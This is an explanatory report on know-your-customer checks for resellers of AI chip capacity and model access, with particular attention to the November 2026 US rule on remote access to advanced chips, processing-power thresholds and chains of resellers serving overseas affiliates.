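# Know-your-customer duties for resellers of AI computing power and model access with overseas affiliates

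## How AI computing power and model access are resold, and what customer checks are for

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks are the steps a company takes, before and during a sale, to find out who a customer is, who owns and controls it, and what it will do with the product. Banks developed them to guard against money laundering. Governments and AI developers now expect something similar from companies that sell access to AI models or time on the specialised chips that train and run them. US rules dominate the subject because US export controls cover most of the chips and American companies make most of the leading models.

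Much of this trade passes through resellers, which are companies that sell on computing power or model access supplied by another company. They include brokers and the "gateways" described below. Resellers generally know their supplier and their customer, but they know little about anyone further along the chain beyond what others choose to tell them. The problem is worse when the customer is an affiliate, a company tied to another by ownership or control, such as the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese group.

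### From chip to final user

Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, sells its data-centre chips to direct customers, which may be distributors, server builders, system integrators or cloud companies. At this first step, Nvidia can see a good deal about who is buying. It reported that three direct customers accounted for 54% of its revenue in the quarter to April 2026.

Nvidia estimates its revenue from indirect customers, who buy through its direct customers, using purchase orders, product specifications and its own sales data. Its geographic figures are based on where the direct customer has its headquarters, but the end customer may be elsewhere. Nvidia's *Segment Information* for the year to January 2026 shows $42.3 billion of revenue from customers with headquarters in Taiwan, where many server builders are based. Nvidia estimated that 76% of the data-centre part of that revenue came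 from end customers in the United States and Europe. This estimate does not show who rents the machines from those end customers.

The server builder mounts the chip in a server and ships it. It has a purchase order and a delivery address, and it may send engineers to install the equipment. After that, the suppliers lose track of the hardware. Nvidia has said "we do not have physical control of our products after sale", so it must also rely on its customers' and partners' compliance programmes.

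Several companies often share the role of data-centre operator. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes a US rule, since rescinded, that allowed for the possibility that different parties own the building, guard it, own the servers, run the digital security and use the computing power. The landlord can see how much electricity a hall draws, and the owner of the servers can see how many chips each account is using. Neither can necessarily see what the tenant is computing, since tenants commonly run their own software and encrypt their data.

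The reseller comes last, leasing a block of servers and renting it out in smaller pieces. Its customers get remote access, meaning they use chips in someone else's data centre over a network. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the customer typically receives no hardware, software or technology. The reseller sees an account name, which may belong to another reseller, along with a means of payment, a network address and the hours used.

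A chipmaker may have only an estimate of how much revenue comes from an end user that buys through cloud providers, even when that user is large. Nvidia, for example, estimated that a single AI research company accounted for a "meaningful amount" of its revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers.

The more scattered part of the market is also growing faster. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026), Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to October 2026 was $107.6 billion. "Hyperscale" buyers, chiefly the biggest public clouds and consumer internet companies, accounted for $60.1 billion, up 71% in a year. The other $47.5 billion came from smaller AI clouds, industrial companies and other enterprises, and had almost tripled. Many of those buyers use their chips themselves and resell nothing, so smaller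 resellers accounted for at most $47.5 billion.

### From model to final user

A developer can sell access to a model without handing over the model itself. The model stays on servers that the developer owns or rents, and the customer's software sends requests and receives answers through an application programming interface (API), a standard connection between programs. A developer that sells directly has the customer's account details and payment record, and can also examine the requests as far as its privacy terms allow. However, it cannot see who uses the customer's own product. If the customer runs a translation app, for example, the developer sees the sentences to translate but not who typed them.

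Many customers buy instead through a cloud marketplace, where a large cloud company offers them models from several developers under its own contract and bills them itself. The cloud company then knows who the customer is, but the developer may learn little more than usage totals, depending on its agreement with the cloud company.

A gateway adds another layer by giving its users one account and one connection to many different models, then forwarding each request to the right supplier. To a supplier, a gateway's thousands of users can look like one large customer. The gateway can tell them apart, but it may have asked them for little more than an email address and a payment card, and some may be resellers themselves.

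When access is sold through a chain of resellers, the company that can read the requests may not know who sent them, and the company that knows the sender may be unable to see the requests or lack the skill to judge them.

### What an overseas affiliate changes

Suppose a company in Singapore asks to rent a thousand chips for six months. It has a genuine registration, local directors, an office and a Singapore bank account, and every document it provides may be authentic. It is legally separate from its shareholders, signs its own contracts and owes its own debts.

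None of this shows whom the company works for. It might use the chips to run a shopping service in Southeast Asia, to train models for engineers at its parent in China, or to do both in the same week on the same machines. The parent can lend it money, guarantee its lease, send it staff and take the results without appearing anywhere in the rental contract. If the parent holds the company's shares through a third company, the Singapore register may show only that third company. There are similar doubts about Megaspeed, a Singapore company with Chinese origins that buys Nvidia chips.

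Affiliates of this kind are a normal part of international business, and serving them is often lawful. Constantin's *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* (2026) reports legal sales of model access to Singapore units of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) explains, however, that US rules of October 2023 require a licence to supply controlled chips to any company whose ultimate parent, the company at the top of its chain of ownership, has its headquarters in China or another embargoed country. The rules were meant to stop groups from using foreign subsidiaries to obtain chips they could not obtain at home. So a seller may need a licence to ship chips to a Singapore company that can buy access to an American model without one.

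### Two harms

The first purpose of customer checks is to stop restricted groups from gaining computing power they may not import. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) describes how Chinese companies that could not receive advanced chips directly were able to rent capacity in data centres abroad, some in Southeast Asia. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) quotes US officials' warning that training AI models on such chips could support military intelligence and weapons of mass destruction.

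Some evidence suggests that renting chips substitutes for buying them. *Managing Export Controls Compliance Across Advanced Technology Sectors*, an overview by Kharon, which sells screening data, cites procurement records that Reuters reviewed in November 2026. The records showed that a Chinese university with military links had bought advanced AI chips through a domestic supplier and rented access to more. But the firms that rented out the chips were Chinese, and a check on customers of data centres outside China would not have caught those contracts.

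For this first harm, the main question is who the customer is. A training run for a Malaysian bank and one for a Chinese AI laboratory can look identical to the owner of the servers, because both can use the same chips at full capacity for the same number of weeks. The law distinguishes them by where the customer and its ultimate parent have their headquarters. Conduct also matters, because some US controls apply to particular military and weapons uses, but a seller that has correctly identified the customer and its parent knows most of what it needs to know.

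The second harm is misuse of models. A customer may use a model to commit fraud, break into computer systems or get help with a weapon. It may also use the model for distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. To do this, a company sends the model a very large number of varied questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. This can be far cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch, but model developers generally forbid it in their terms.

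Identity checks also help against distillation, because an affiliate of a rival laboratory has an obvious motive, and a seller that knows whom it has banned can refuse that customer a second account. But a customer whose identity documents are in order can still distil a model, and a thief can take over an honest customer's account. The seller cannot recognise distillation from any single request, because each may be an ordinary question about chemistry or programming. It has to look at the volume and pattern of thousands of requests, which it can see only after it has begun serving the customer.

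### The four steps, as banks take them

A bank first identifies the customer by collecting a name, an address and a registration number. When the customer is a company, the bank also asks for its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it, even if its register names someone else. US rules for financial institutions, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Part 1010* (2024), have separate sections on customer identification and beneficial ownership. The bank then verifies the answers against a source the customer did not write, such as a company registry or a passport. Next it works out what the account is for, so it has some idea of what normal activity would look like. After that, it keeps monitoring the account and asks again when the activity differs from what it expected.

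For the Singapore company with its thousand chips, the first two steps would establish its registration, its shareholders and, with luck, its ultimate parent. The third would cover why a business of that size needs so much computing power and who will log in. The fourth would detect a change of owner in the third month, or a group of new users connecting from another country.

Comparing resellers with banks somewhat overstates how well a reseller can monitor its customers. A bank handles the money it monitors, whereas a company that rents out chips may see only that they are in use. Morgan Lewis observes that data centres are neither police nor financial institutions, and that many of their judgements about customers will inevitably be wrong.

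### The basics of US export control

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers the Export Administration Regulations, which govern the export of goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The regulations can also apply when an item moves from one foreign country to another. A licence is BIS's permission for a particular export or other regulated activity, and it can carry conditions. Under a rule published in the Federal Register in January 2026, companies in China that receive certain advanced chips under licence must themselves run "rigorous" know-your-customer (KYC) procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

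Many of the strictest rules refer to Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. The group includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Macau is not in it, so the chip rules name it separately. From here on, "restricted-country company" means a company headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, or one whose ultimate parent is headquartered there.

Whether a seller needs a licence often depends on its knowledge, which BIS's *Part 772* defines to include awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen. Officials can infer that awareness when a person consciously disregards known facts or wilfully avoids learning them. In July 2025 an exporter agreed to pay $140 million in a settlement that, according to Morgan Lewis, was the first to rest on the "high probability" part of the definition.

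A red flag is a sign of possible diversion that a seller must resolve before going ahead. The examples in BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732* include a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers and a shipment whose final destination is a freight forwarder. Morgan Lewis lists newer red flags for AI chips, which BIS published in May 2025. They include a customer that will not disclose where its ultimate parent is headquartered and a company that rents out computing power but cannot affirm that its users are not headquartered in China.

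If a red flag appears, the seller must inquire and then weigh everything again. If it still has reason for concern, it must either drop the deal or submit the facts to BIS and wait. It may not protect itself by telling its sales staff to avoid the subject. BIS calls this "self-blinding" and usually treats it as an aggravating factor.

These checks are narrower than a bank's. The BIS guidance lets a seller rely on what the customer says without verifying it, unless there is a red flag or an express requirement in the regulations, whereas a bank has to check even customers who look ordinary. The November 2026 remote-access rule moves chip exporters closer to the banks' position. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that BIS now expects exporters to keep records of a foreign data centre's own customer checks.

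Two American lists of companies come up often in this field, and news reports tend to call both of them blacklists. One is the Commerce Department's Entity List, which names parties that need a licence to receive US-controlled goods and technology. Kharon notes that for most of them, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security presumes that it will refuse a licence. A seller that supplies a listed party with these goods or technology without a licence breaks the law, even if it didn't know about the listing. Any such list has a weakness because it identifies parties by name. Kharon found that Chinese firms, including the chip designer Biren, had responded to listings by quickly setting up new subsidiaries that were not on the list.

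The Pentagon keeps the 1260H list, named after a section of a 2021 defense act, which identifies "Chinese military companies" operating directly or indirectly in the United States. The list mostly restricts what the Pentagon may buy from these companies, whereas the Entity List restricts what anyone may supply to the companies on it. According to WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026), the 1260H list began as a tool to "name and shame", and Congress added consequences later. Since 30 June 2026, the Pentagon may not sign or renew procurement contracts with listed companies or entities they control. From June 2027, a further ban will cover many goods and services that contain theirs.

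Alibaba and Baidu were added to the 1260H list in June 2026. The listing alone does not prohibit American companies from selling to them, but it gives sellers reason to check more carefully. Holland & Knight (2026) warns that dealings with a listed company can also fall under separate export restrictions on military end users.

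## The US rule on remote access to advanced chips

The November 2026 remote-access rule covers any restricted-country company that gets access to enough computing power through a data centre outside the United States, whether or not the company is on the Entity List or the 1260H list.

Earlier rules left it unclear whether this kind of rental was covered. The 2023 licence requirement for supplying chips to such companies did not expressly cover a data centre that kept the chips and sold only their computing power. BIS confirmed that requirement in May 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026). National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose in the ranking of AI chip importers as companies built data centres there to serve customers in China.

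BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It is an interim final rule, so companies must already comply, although BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. BIS (2026) said in its announcement that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. The law firm WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the government was split over whether to issue the rule, and doubts that existing law gives BIS the authority to issue it. The firm also notes that the rule does not define "remote access".

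The rule uses the term "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead of AI because an executive order changed the official term. The most important part for companies that rent out computing power is a new section, 744.24, of the Export Administration Regulations. Other parts tighten the rules for chip factories and, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), remove an earlier control on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

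### What needs a licence

Under section 744.24, a company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it knows that they are going to a data centre that gives, or will give, restricted-country companies access to more than 12,000,000 units of processing performance. "Knowledge" has its usual meaning in export law, so awareness of a high probability is enough. BIS decides applications case by case, and exporters cannot use any licence exceptions. National Law Review says BIS can also inform a particular company that it needs a licence because its items are at risk of ending up in such a data centre.

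US export law sorts products by classification number. Section 744.24 covers advanced chips (3A090), the computers built around them (4A090) and the associated software and technology. It also covers products in other categories, such as encryption equipment, that contain the same chips. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) confirmed in June that the older controls applied to those products too. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the section omits high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor.

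US export law normally has a *de minimis* provision, which exempts a foreign-made product if American content makes up a small enough share of its value. Morrison Foerster explains that companies may not rely on it when someone in the supply chain knows of a use that section 744.24 prohibits. In that case, the rule treats a server assembled in Taiwan around Nvidia chips the same as the chips, even if most of its parts are foreign.

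Section 744.24 applies to data centres in every country except the United States. Its wording excludes US data centres because a company that installs chips there has neither exported them nor transferred them within a foreign country. A Chinese group's subsidiary can therefore rent a thousand chips in Texas without anyone needing a licence under the section, but the same contract for machines in Norway would require one.

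The rule covers 22 restricted countries plus Macau, and treats Hong Kong as part of China. The list in Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) includes Cambodia, Iraq and Lebanon, although most commentary is about China. The rule treats a Cambodian bank that rents computing power in Thailand the same way as a Chinese bank that does so.

### Counting to 12,000,000

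The unit is total processing performance (TPP), the US government's measure of a chip's computing power:

TPP = 2 × (peak multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions) × (bit length of the operation)

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, which is most of what a chip does when it trains or runs an AI model. The formula includes a 2 because the multiplication and the addition count as separate operations. Bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number. Because the formula includes bit length, a manufacturer can't raise a chip's TPP just by using shorter numbers. A chip that handles twice as many numbers of half the length has the same TPP.

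Nvidia's H100 can perform about 495 trillion of these operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16, or about 15,800 (more exactly, 15,832). "Aggregate TPP" is the sum of the TPPs of all the chips in a group. A customer therefore needs at least 758 H100s to exceed the threshold of 12,000,000.

BIS did not translate the threshold into hardware. National Law Review made these estimates:

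| Hardware | Approximate TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 chip | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X chip | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 chip | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 chip | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia GB200 rack (72 chips) | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Nvidia GB300 rack (72 chips) | 3,888,000 | 4 |

Four racks of recent equipment is a small order for a cloud company, and as chips get faster, fewer racks will be enough to reach the threshold unless BIS raises it. The AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that BIS issued in January 2025 and never enforced, would have let a customer receive 26,900,000 TPP a year without a licence. The new threshold is less than half of that, and it counts the computing power that restricted-country companies can use at any of the linked sites rather than chips shipped.

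Slower chips also count. Fenwick's *BIS Publishes New FAQs Related to Updated Advanced Computing/Supercomputing Rules* explains that the 2023 definitions covered some data-centre chips with a TPP of only 1,600 if their performance was high enough relative to their area. But a customer would need more than 7,500 of these chips to pass the threshold.

TPP measures speed, and the threshold has no time element. On its face, the threshold counts the same aggregate TPP for a customer that rents 800 H100s for a weekend as for one that rents them for a year, although the weekend customer can do far less with them.

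Suppose a reseller rents 400 H100s to each of two Singapore companies, at two different sites, and both companies have ultimate parents in China. Each customer has access to 400 × 15,832, or 6,332,800 TPP, a little over half the threshold. Together they have access to 12,665,600 TPP, which exceeds it. Whether anyone needs a licence depends on whether the two sites count as one site and the two customers as one customer.

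The rule defines "linked data centers" as facilities whose physical or digital connections let them operate together by sharing resources, balancing workloads and replicating data, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026). If a reseller runs two sites through one system that moves jobs to wherever there is room, the sites are linked, even if they are in different cities. Two sites that have only the same owner and an internet connection probably are not linked. Cases in between will be harder to judge, and Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider keeping the machines that serve restricted-country customers separate from the rest.

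Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer conclude that the rule does not clearly resolve whether an operator must add together the access it gives to separate restricted customers. BIS's explanation can support either reading. When introducing the licence requirement, BIS refers to a significant volume of computing power for "an entity" headquartered in a restricted country, which suggests counting each customer alone. A few lines later, on data centres that change their use, it refers to significant volumes for "companies", which could support counting customers together.

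The purpose of the rule does not settle the question either. BIS wants to keep restricted-country companies from getting enough computing power to train or run advanced models. Two unrelated companies with 400 chips each cannot ordinarily combine them for one training run, which favours counting them separately. But if BIS never added customers together, a corporate group could stay under the threshold by dividing a large order among its subsidiaries. The case for adding customers together is much stronger when both have the same parent, because one company may be using all 800 chips. Until BIS answers the question, a cautious reseller will treat 757 H100s as the combined limit for all restricted-country customers at its linked sites.

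### Customers acting for someone else

The rule covers computing power that a data centre provides "to or for" a restricted-country company, even if another company signs the rental contract. If a Singaporean broker rents 800 H100s and lets a laboratory in Shanghai use them, the data centre is giving the laboratory indirect access.

The BIS rule also covers some customers that use the computing power themselves but pass on what they make with it. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the rule's introduction describes three such cases: the customer trains AI models for a restricted-country company, takes part in training such models, or only provides models to such a company. Jones Day, in *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), and Katten also read the rule as covering models that a customer trains for or supplies to restricted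 companies.

The first case is fairly easy to apply. Suppose a Malaysian software company with no Chinese owners rents 800 H100s to train a model that a Beijing company has ordered. The chip supplier needs a licence if it knows about the order, just as it would if the Beijing company had rented the chips directly.

The limits of the third case are much less clear. A Japanese developer might train a model for general sale on rented chips and then sell access to thousands of businesses, including the subsidiary of a Chinese retailer. Read literally, the third case covers this developer, because it is providing a model to a restricted-country company. It is unclear whether BIS would count all the computing power the developer rents or only the small part that serves the subsidiary. If all of it counts, one minor customer could push a data centre over the threshold.

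In practice, the knowledge requirement limits the rule's reach. A data centre operator that has asked reasonable questions and seen no sign that the ultimate buyer is Chinese does not have the required knowledge. But operators now have a reason to ask their larger customers whom they train models for and where they sell them. Few rental contracts would previously have required customers to disclose this.

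### When the use changes later

Section 744.24 also applies to what happens to chips after shipment, because chips stay in use for years and a supplier can judge only what it knows on the day it ships them.

BIS treats a change from a permitted use of the chips to a prohibited one as a transfer within the country, which needs a licence even if the chips stay in the same racks under the same operator. Suppose a data centre in Norway imports 2,000 H100s and rents them to a bank and a film studio. A year later the bank leaves, and the operator offers 800 of the chips to the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese group. The data centre's owner, its operator or whoever else makes the transfer must get the licence. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer point out that this applies to whoever has the equipment, even a company that took no part in the original export.

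If a Chinese group bought the film studio, the chips the studio uses would presumably also start to count towards the threshold, even if its use stayed the same, because its ultimate parent would then be in China. An operator that checks its customers only when they sign up could therefore cross the threshold without signing a new contract.

Under section 744.24(e), a company that ships covered items without a licence must in specified circumstances warn the recipient that some later uses will need BIS's authorisation, according to Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026). Jones Day write that the notice must state that using the items to give restricted-country companies more than 12,000,000 TPP requires a licence, and that the party that uses or transfers them for this purpose must obtain it. National Law Review adds that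 the seller must tell the recipient to follow BIS's know-your-customer guidance.

The notice is a small burden on the seller, and it makes enforcement easier because an operator that has received the warning will struggle to argue later that it thought the rules stopped applying after delivery. But the notice does not show the seller who is using the chips.

### What a seller must find out

BIS relies on the data centre's own checks of its customers. A seller that wants to show it had no knowledge of a prohibited use must obtain information about those checks and be able to give it to BIS. This expectation appears in Note 3 to section 744.24, which National Law Review quotes. The checks must cover whether people or companies in Macau or a D:5 country directly or indirectly own or control any of the data centre's customers.

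This question is broader than the licence test. Only restricted-country companies count towards the threshold, but the checks must also identify lesser degrees of ownership and control. For example, if a Chinese investor holds 30% of a Thai company, the company may have no ultimate parent in China and may not count towards the threshold, but the stake still belongs in the data centre's records. BIS says the broader question is meant to stop companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings and spin-offs.

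Jones Day goes further and says the licence requirement itself covers entities that restricted-country persons own or control. BIS's introduction to the rule does not support that, since it consistently refers to where the company or its ultimate parent is headquartered.

Some data centres will refuse to answer. They may have promised their customers confidentiality, or they may worry that a chip supplier with its own cloud business will use the list to poach those customers. Others, especially those that rent to resellers, will be willing but won't have the information.

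Under Note 3, a data centre's refusal or inability to provide enough information is "a red flag that presumptively provides you with 'knowledge'", unless the seller can resolve it before going ahead. Law firms' descriptions differ because each summarises half of the note. National Law Review says the seller must resolve the red flag before proceeding, and Katten tells sellers they are "presumed to know" of a prohibited use.

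Under the half that Katten emphasise, BIS can start from the data centre's failure to answer and leave the seller to explain why it was entitled to ship. With an ordinary red flag, BIS would normally have to prove the seller's knowledge, using the ignored warning as part of the evidence. The seller is in the same position whether the data centre refuses to answer or honestly cannot. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer conclude that a supplier cannot treat missing customer information as evidence that it needs no licence.

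The presumption can be overcome, as National Law Review emphasises, but the note's wording does not settle what would be enough. An independent audit of the customer list might be, or a breakdown of customers by the location of their ultimate parents, with the names removed. A one-line assurance from the data centre that had just declined to answer probably would not be. "Sufficient information" is also open to judgement, and sellers will have to decide how much detail to demand without any BIS cases under the rule to guide them.

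### Services already running

BIS did not exempt data centres that were already renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies when the rule came out. An operator that wants to continue must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, or "face future export restrictions". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer stress that the operator must have the licence by then, so one that applies before that date can still miss the deadline if BIS is slow.

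The provision applies to data centres that provide a "significant volume" of computing power. Jones Day notes that the rule does not expressly define this phrase, and assumes it means more than 12,000,000 TPP. That is the most natural reading, since BIS uses almost the same words elsewhere to describe what the threshold measures. But an operator supplying 11,000,000 TPP to a Chinese customer cannot be sure that it can ignore the deadline.

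It is also unclear how the deadline fits with the rest of section 744.24. The main licence requirement applies to a transaction, such as an export or a change of use, and a data centre that keeps serving the same customer with the same chips may not have made one. That may be why the stated consequence is a restriction on future exports, which would hurt operators that need new chips much more than those that do not. A separate, shorter concession let shipments already on their way when the rule appeared continue under the old rules if they arrived within 30 days.

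Existing operators are also worried because BIS now interprets section 744.23(a)(3), which dates from 2023, as having always covered some remote access. On this reading, a supplier needed a licence if a restricted-country company was the exclusive or primary remote user of a data centre, meaning it used more than 50% of the site's computing power. National Law Review describes the effect as retroactive, because many companies had believed that renting out chips in this way was lawful. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past arrangements "contestable".

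The two tests apply to different data centres. Suppose a small reseller has 600 H100s at one site and rents 400 of them to a Chinese group's subsidiary. The customer has about 6,300,000 TPP, well under the new threshold, but it uses two-thirds of the site, so the 50% test applies. At a site with 10,000 H100s, a customer that rents 800 uses only 8% of the computing power but exceeds the new threshold. A reseller therefore has to know each restricted-country customer's share of a site as well as the total that all of them use.

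The older test also complicates the decision to apply for a licence by February. An operator whose main customer is Chinese would have to describe the arrangement to BIS, which may already think it needed a licence in 2023. Such an operator has good reason to take legal advice before applying.

### The exception for recommender systems

Section 744.24 does not require a licence for "commercial recommender systems". Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) describes these as systems used mainly to filter and suggest products, services or content, based on factors such as a person's past purchases, search history and demographics. Online shops and social media companies run them on a very large scale. BIS made the exception because, in its view, these systems do not pose the same threat to national security.

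Companies that use the exception must report it to BIS. According to Legal 500, the exception does not cover systems that incorporate generative models, which produce text, images or other content. For example, a Chinese-owned shopping site could rent 2,000 chips in Europe under the exception to decide which shoes to show each visitor, but it would probably lose the exception if it added a chatbot to the same system to discuss the shoes.

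That distinction may be hard to maintain, because shops and video services increasingly build generative models into their search and recommendations. Resellers will also find it difficult to enforce, because a customer can switch overnight from ranking products to training a language model without the reseller noticing. In most cases the reseller will have to rely on the customer's description of its use, perhaps backed by a contractual promise and a right to inspect.

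### The five-country requirement

The rule adds a second licence requirement that applies regardless of who rents the computing power. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, or to transfer them within any of those countries. BIS chose the five because it sees a higher-than-normal risk that chips sent there will end up with someone else. This requirement has no minimum quantity comparable to the 12,000,000 TPP threshold, so a supplier needs a licence even to send chips to a reseller in Kuala Lumpur that serves only Malaysian hospitals.

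The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser. BIS has also threatened import restrictions, tighter controls on chip exports and other measures against governments that tolerate evasion. Holland & Knight reports a separate new requirement for the United Arab Emirates that exempts transactions involving only certain preapproved entities.

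The five-country requirement does not apply if the company receiving or using the chips, or its ultimate parent, is headquartered in the United States. In return, the supplier must send BIS monthly reports. The exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones, since an American company's Singapore subsidiary can import chips without waiting for a licence while a Singaporean competitor has to apply for one.

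The exemption covers only the licence requirement based on the chips' location. If the American company's subsidiary then rents 800 H100s to a Chinese group's affiliate, section 744.24 applies to the subsidiary just as it would to the Singaporean competitor. An American-owned reseller therefore still has to find out who its customers are.

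## Who in a chain of resellers must check whom

Know-your-customer checks are harder when the customer is a reseller, because the company using the chips may be three contracts away from the company that owns them.

Suppose a US cloud company owns a data centre in Japan and rents 800 H100 chips there to a reseller in Singapore. The reseller leases them all to a Malaysian broker, which rents them to the Thai subsidiary of a Chinese group. Only the broker has dealt with the subsidiary, and the cloud company has never heard of it. Yet 800 H100s exceed the threshold in the November 2026 remote-access rule, so whether the arrangement needs a licence depends on the subsidiary.

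Lawmakers could assign the duty to check in several ways. They could make the original supplier answer for its resellers, so that the cloud company faces penalties if the Singapore reseller does not identify its customers. They could make each reseller answer only for itself. Or they could let a seller rely on another company's checks but remain liable if those checks are poor.

### Making the supplier answer: the 2024 proposal

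The most complete plan for supplier responsibility is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), called the 2024 cloud identification proposal here. It mainly targeted hackers who rented American servers, launched attacks from them and moved on before investigators could trace the activity. Foreign resellers that kept no record of their customers made the hackers harder to trace. An executive order of January 2021 required the Commerce Department to propose identity checks, and another of October 2023 extended that mandate to cover foreign resellers and the training of large AI models.

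The proposal covers "infrastructure as a service", which means renting out processing, storage or networks on which customers can run software they choose. This includes renting out AI chips, but probably not providing access to a finished model through an API, because the customer cannot install its own software.

American resellers would have the same duties as the original American provider, although they could adopt the provider's procedures by agreement. Foreign subsidiaries of American companies would not count as US providers. A Singapore subsidiary that resold its American parent's capacity would presumably count as a foreign reseller, but one that owned a data centre there would appear to fall outside the proposal.

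Each provider would need a written customer identification programme. It would first have to establish whether a customer and all its beneficial owners were US persons, in which case it could stop there. From a foreign customer it would have to collect at least:

- its name, address and the places from which it would use the service
- for a company, the country under whose law it exists and the names of its beneficial owners
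- the means and source of payment
- an email address and telephone number
- the internet addresses used to reach the account, with the date and time of each access.

Before opening an account, the provider would have to verify the customer's identity, using documents or other methods, well enough to form a "reasonable belief" that it knew who the customer was. Its programme would also have to state when it would refuse, restrict or close an account it could not verify. It would have to keep the records for at least two years after the account closed or the customer last used it. This goes well beyond earlier practice. Companies commenting on an early version in 2021 reported that providers normally asked for an email address and a payment method, and collected no uniform set of data beyond that.

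The proposal defines a beneficial owner as an individual who exercises "substantial control" over the customer or owns or controls at least 25% of it. This definition helps an investigator find a person after an attack, but it is less useful for export control, because the chip rules depend on where a company's ultimate parent has its headquarters. If the Chinese group in the example has thousands of small shareholders, there may be no individual who owns 25% of the Thai subsidiary. The broker could then list a managing director in Bangkok as the beneficial owner, and the form would be complete and accurate without mentioning China. Providers could ask for the ultimate parent as well, but the minimum list does not include it.

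### What the supplier would learn about its resellers

An American provider could supply a foreign reseller only if the reseller ran an identification programme of the same standard. The provider would have to give the Commerce Department a copy of that programme within ten calendar days of being asked. If the provider received evidence that the reseller was not following the programme, it would have to take steps to close the reseller's account. It would have to end the relationship within 30 days if it knew the reseller had not fixed the problem.

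Every year the provider would certify its own programme and those of all its foreign resellers. The certification would list the resellers, describe how each company verified its customers, and state how many foreign accounts remained unverified and when the provider would close them. Before supplying a new foreign reseller, the provider would also have to notify the department of that reseller's programme.

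Most of this information concerns procedures. The Singapore reseller would send the cloud company a description of its checks and some statistics, but would normally keep the names of its verified customers in its own files. The programme would have to restrict other companies' access to those records, with exceptions for lawful access and for sharing information about threats. An investigator would know which reseller to ask for the broker's name, but would still have to request it from a company in Singapore.

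It is also unclear how far down the chain the duty would extend. In the proposal's introduction, the Bureau of Industry and Security describes a foreign reseller as a foreign person with an account at a US provider. On that reading, the Singapore reseller must identify the Malaysian broker, but nobody has to make the broker identify the Thai subsidiary. The rule's definition refers only to an "Infrastructure as a Service Account", without specifying whose, and the duties apply to providers that "enable, or otherwise allow" foreign resellers to sell their products. That wording could include the broker, but the cloud company would then be answerable for a business it might not know exists, and the proposal does not expressly require the reseller to disclose it.

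### Training runs, exemptions and cost

If a foreign customer trained a large AI model that someone could use in cyberattacks, the foreign reseller would have 15 days to report the training run to its American provider, which would have to pass the report to the department within 30 days of the transaction. The report would identify the customer and its ultimate beneficial owner, estimate the number of calculations, give the start and end dates, and describe how the customer protected the finished model from theft. If the reseller failed to report and did not correct the failure, the provider would have to suspend supply to the reseller.

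The duty would apply only if the provider or reseller knew of the training run, with "knowledge" defined as broadly as in export law. Resellers often cannot see what their customers compute, so many reports would depend on what customers disclosed or on inferences from the size of their orders. The proposal left the technical definition of a large model to later rules.

A provider could be exempted from the identification duties, though not from the duty to report training runs, by running an approved programme to detect and deter abuse. Its directors or a senior manager would have to approve the programme, which would have to cover the provider's resellers. The Commerce Secretary would also consider whether the provider cooperated with law enforcement and shared data on abuse with other companies. An exemption could cover a single foreign reseller. Offering these exemptions is reasonable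 if the aim is to stop hackers, who can be detected by their conduct. But a Chinese group training an ordinary language model on rented chips would show few signs of abuse, so an exempt provider could serve it for years without learning who it was.

BIS estimated the annualised cost to American companies at between $270,672 and $171.7 million. The range is so wide mainly because BIS did not know how many resellers there were. The low estimate assumed 25 providers and no American resellers. The high estimate added all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers, although BIS thought most of them resold no cloud services. The high estimate averages about $93,000 per firm.

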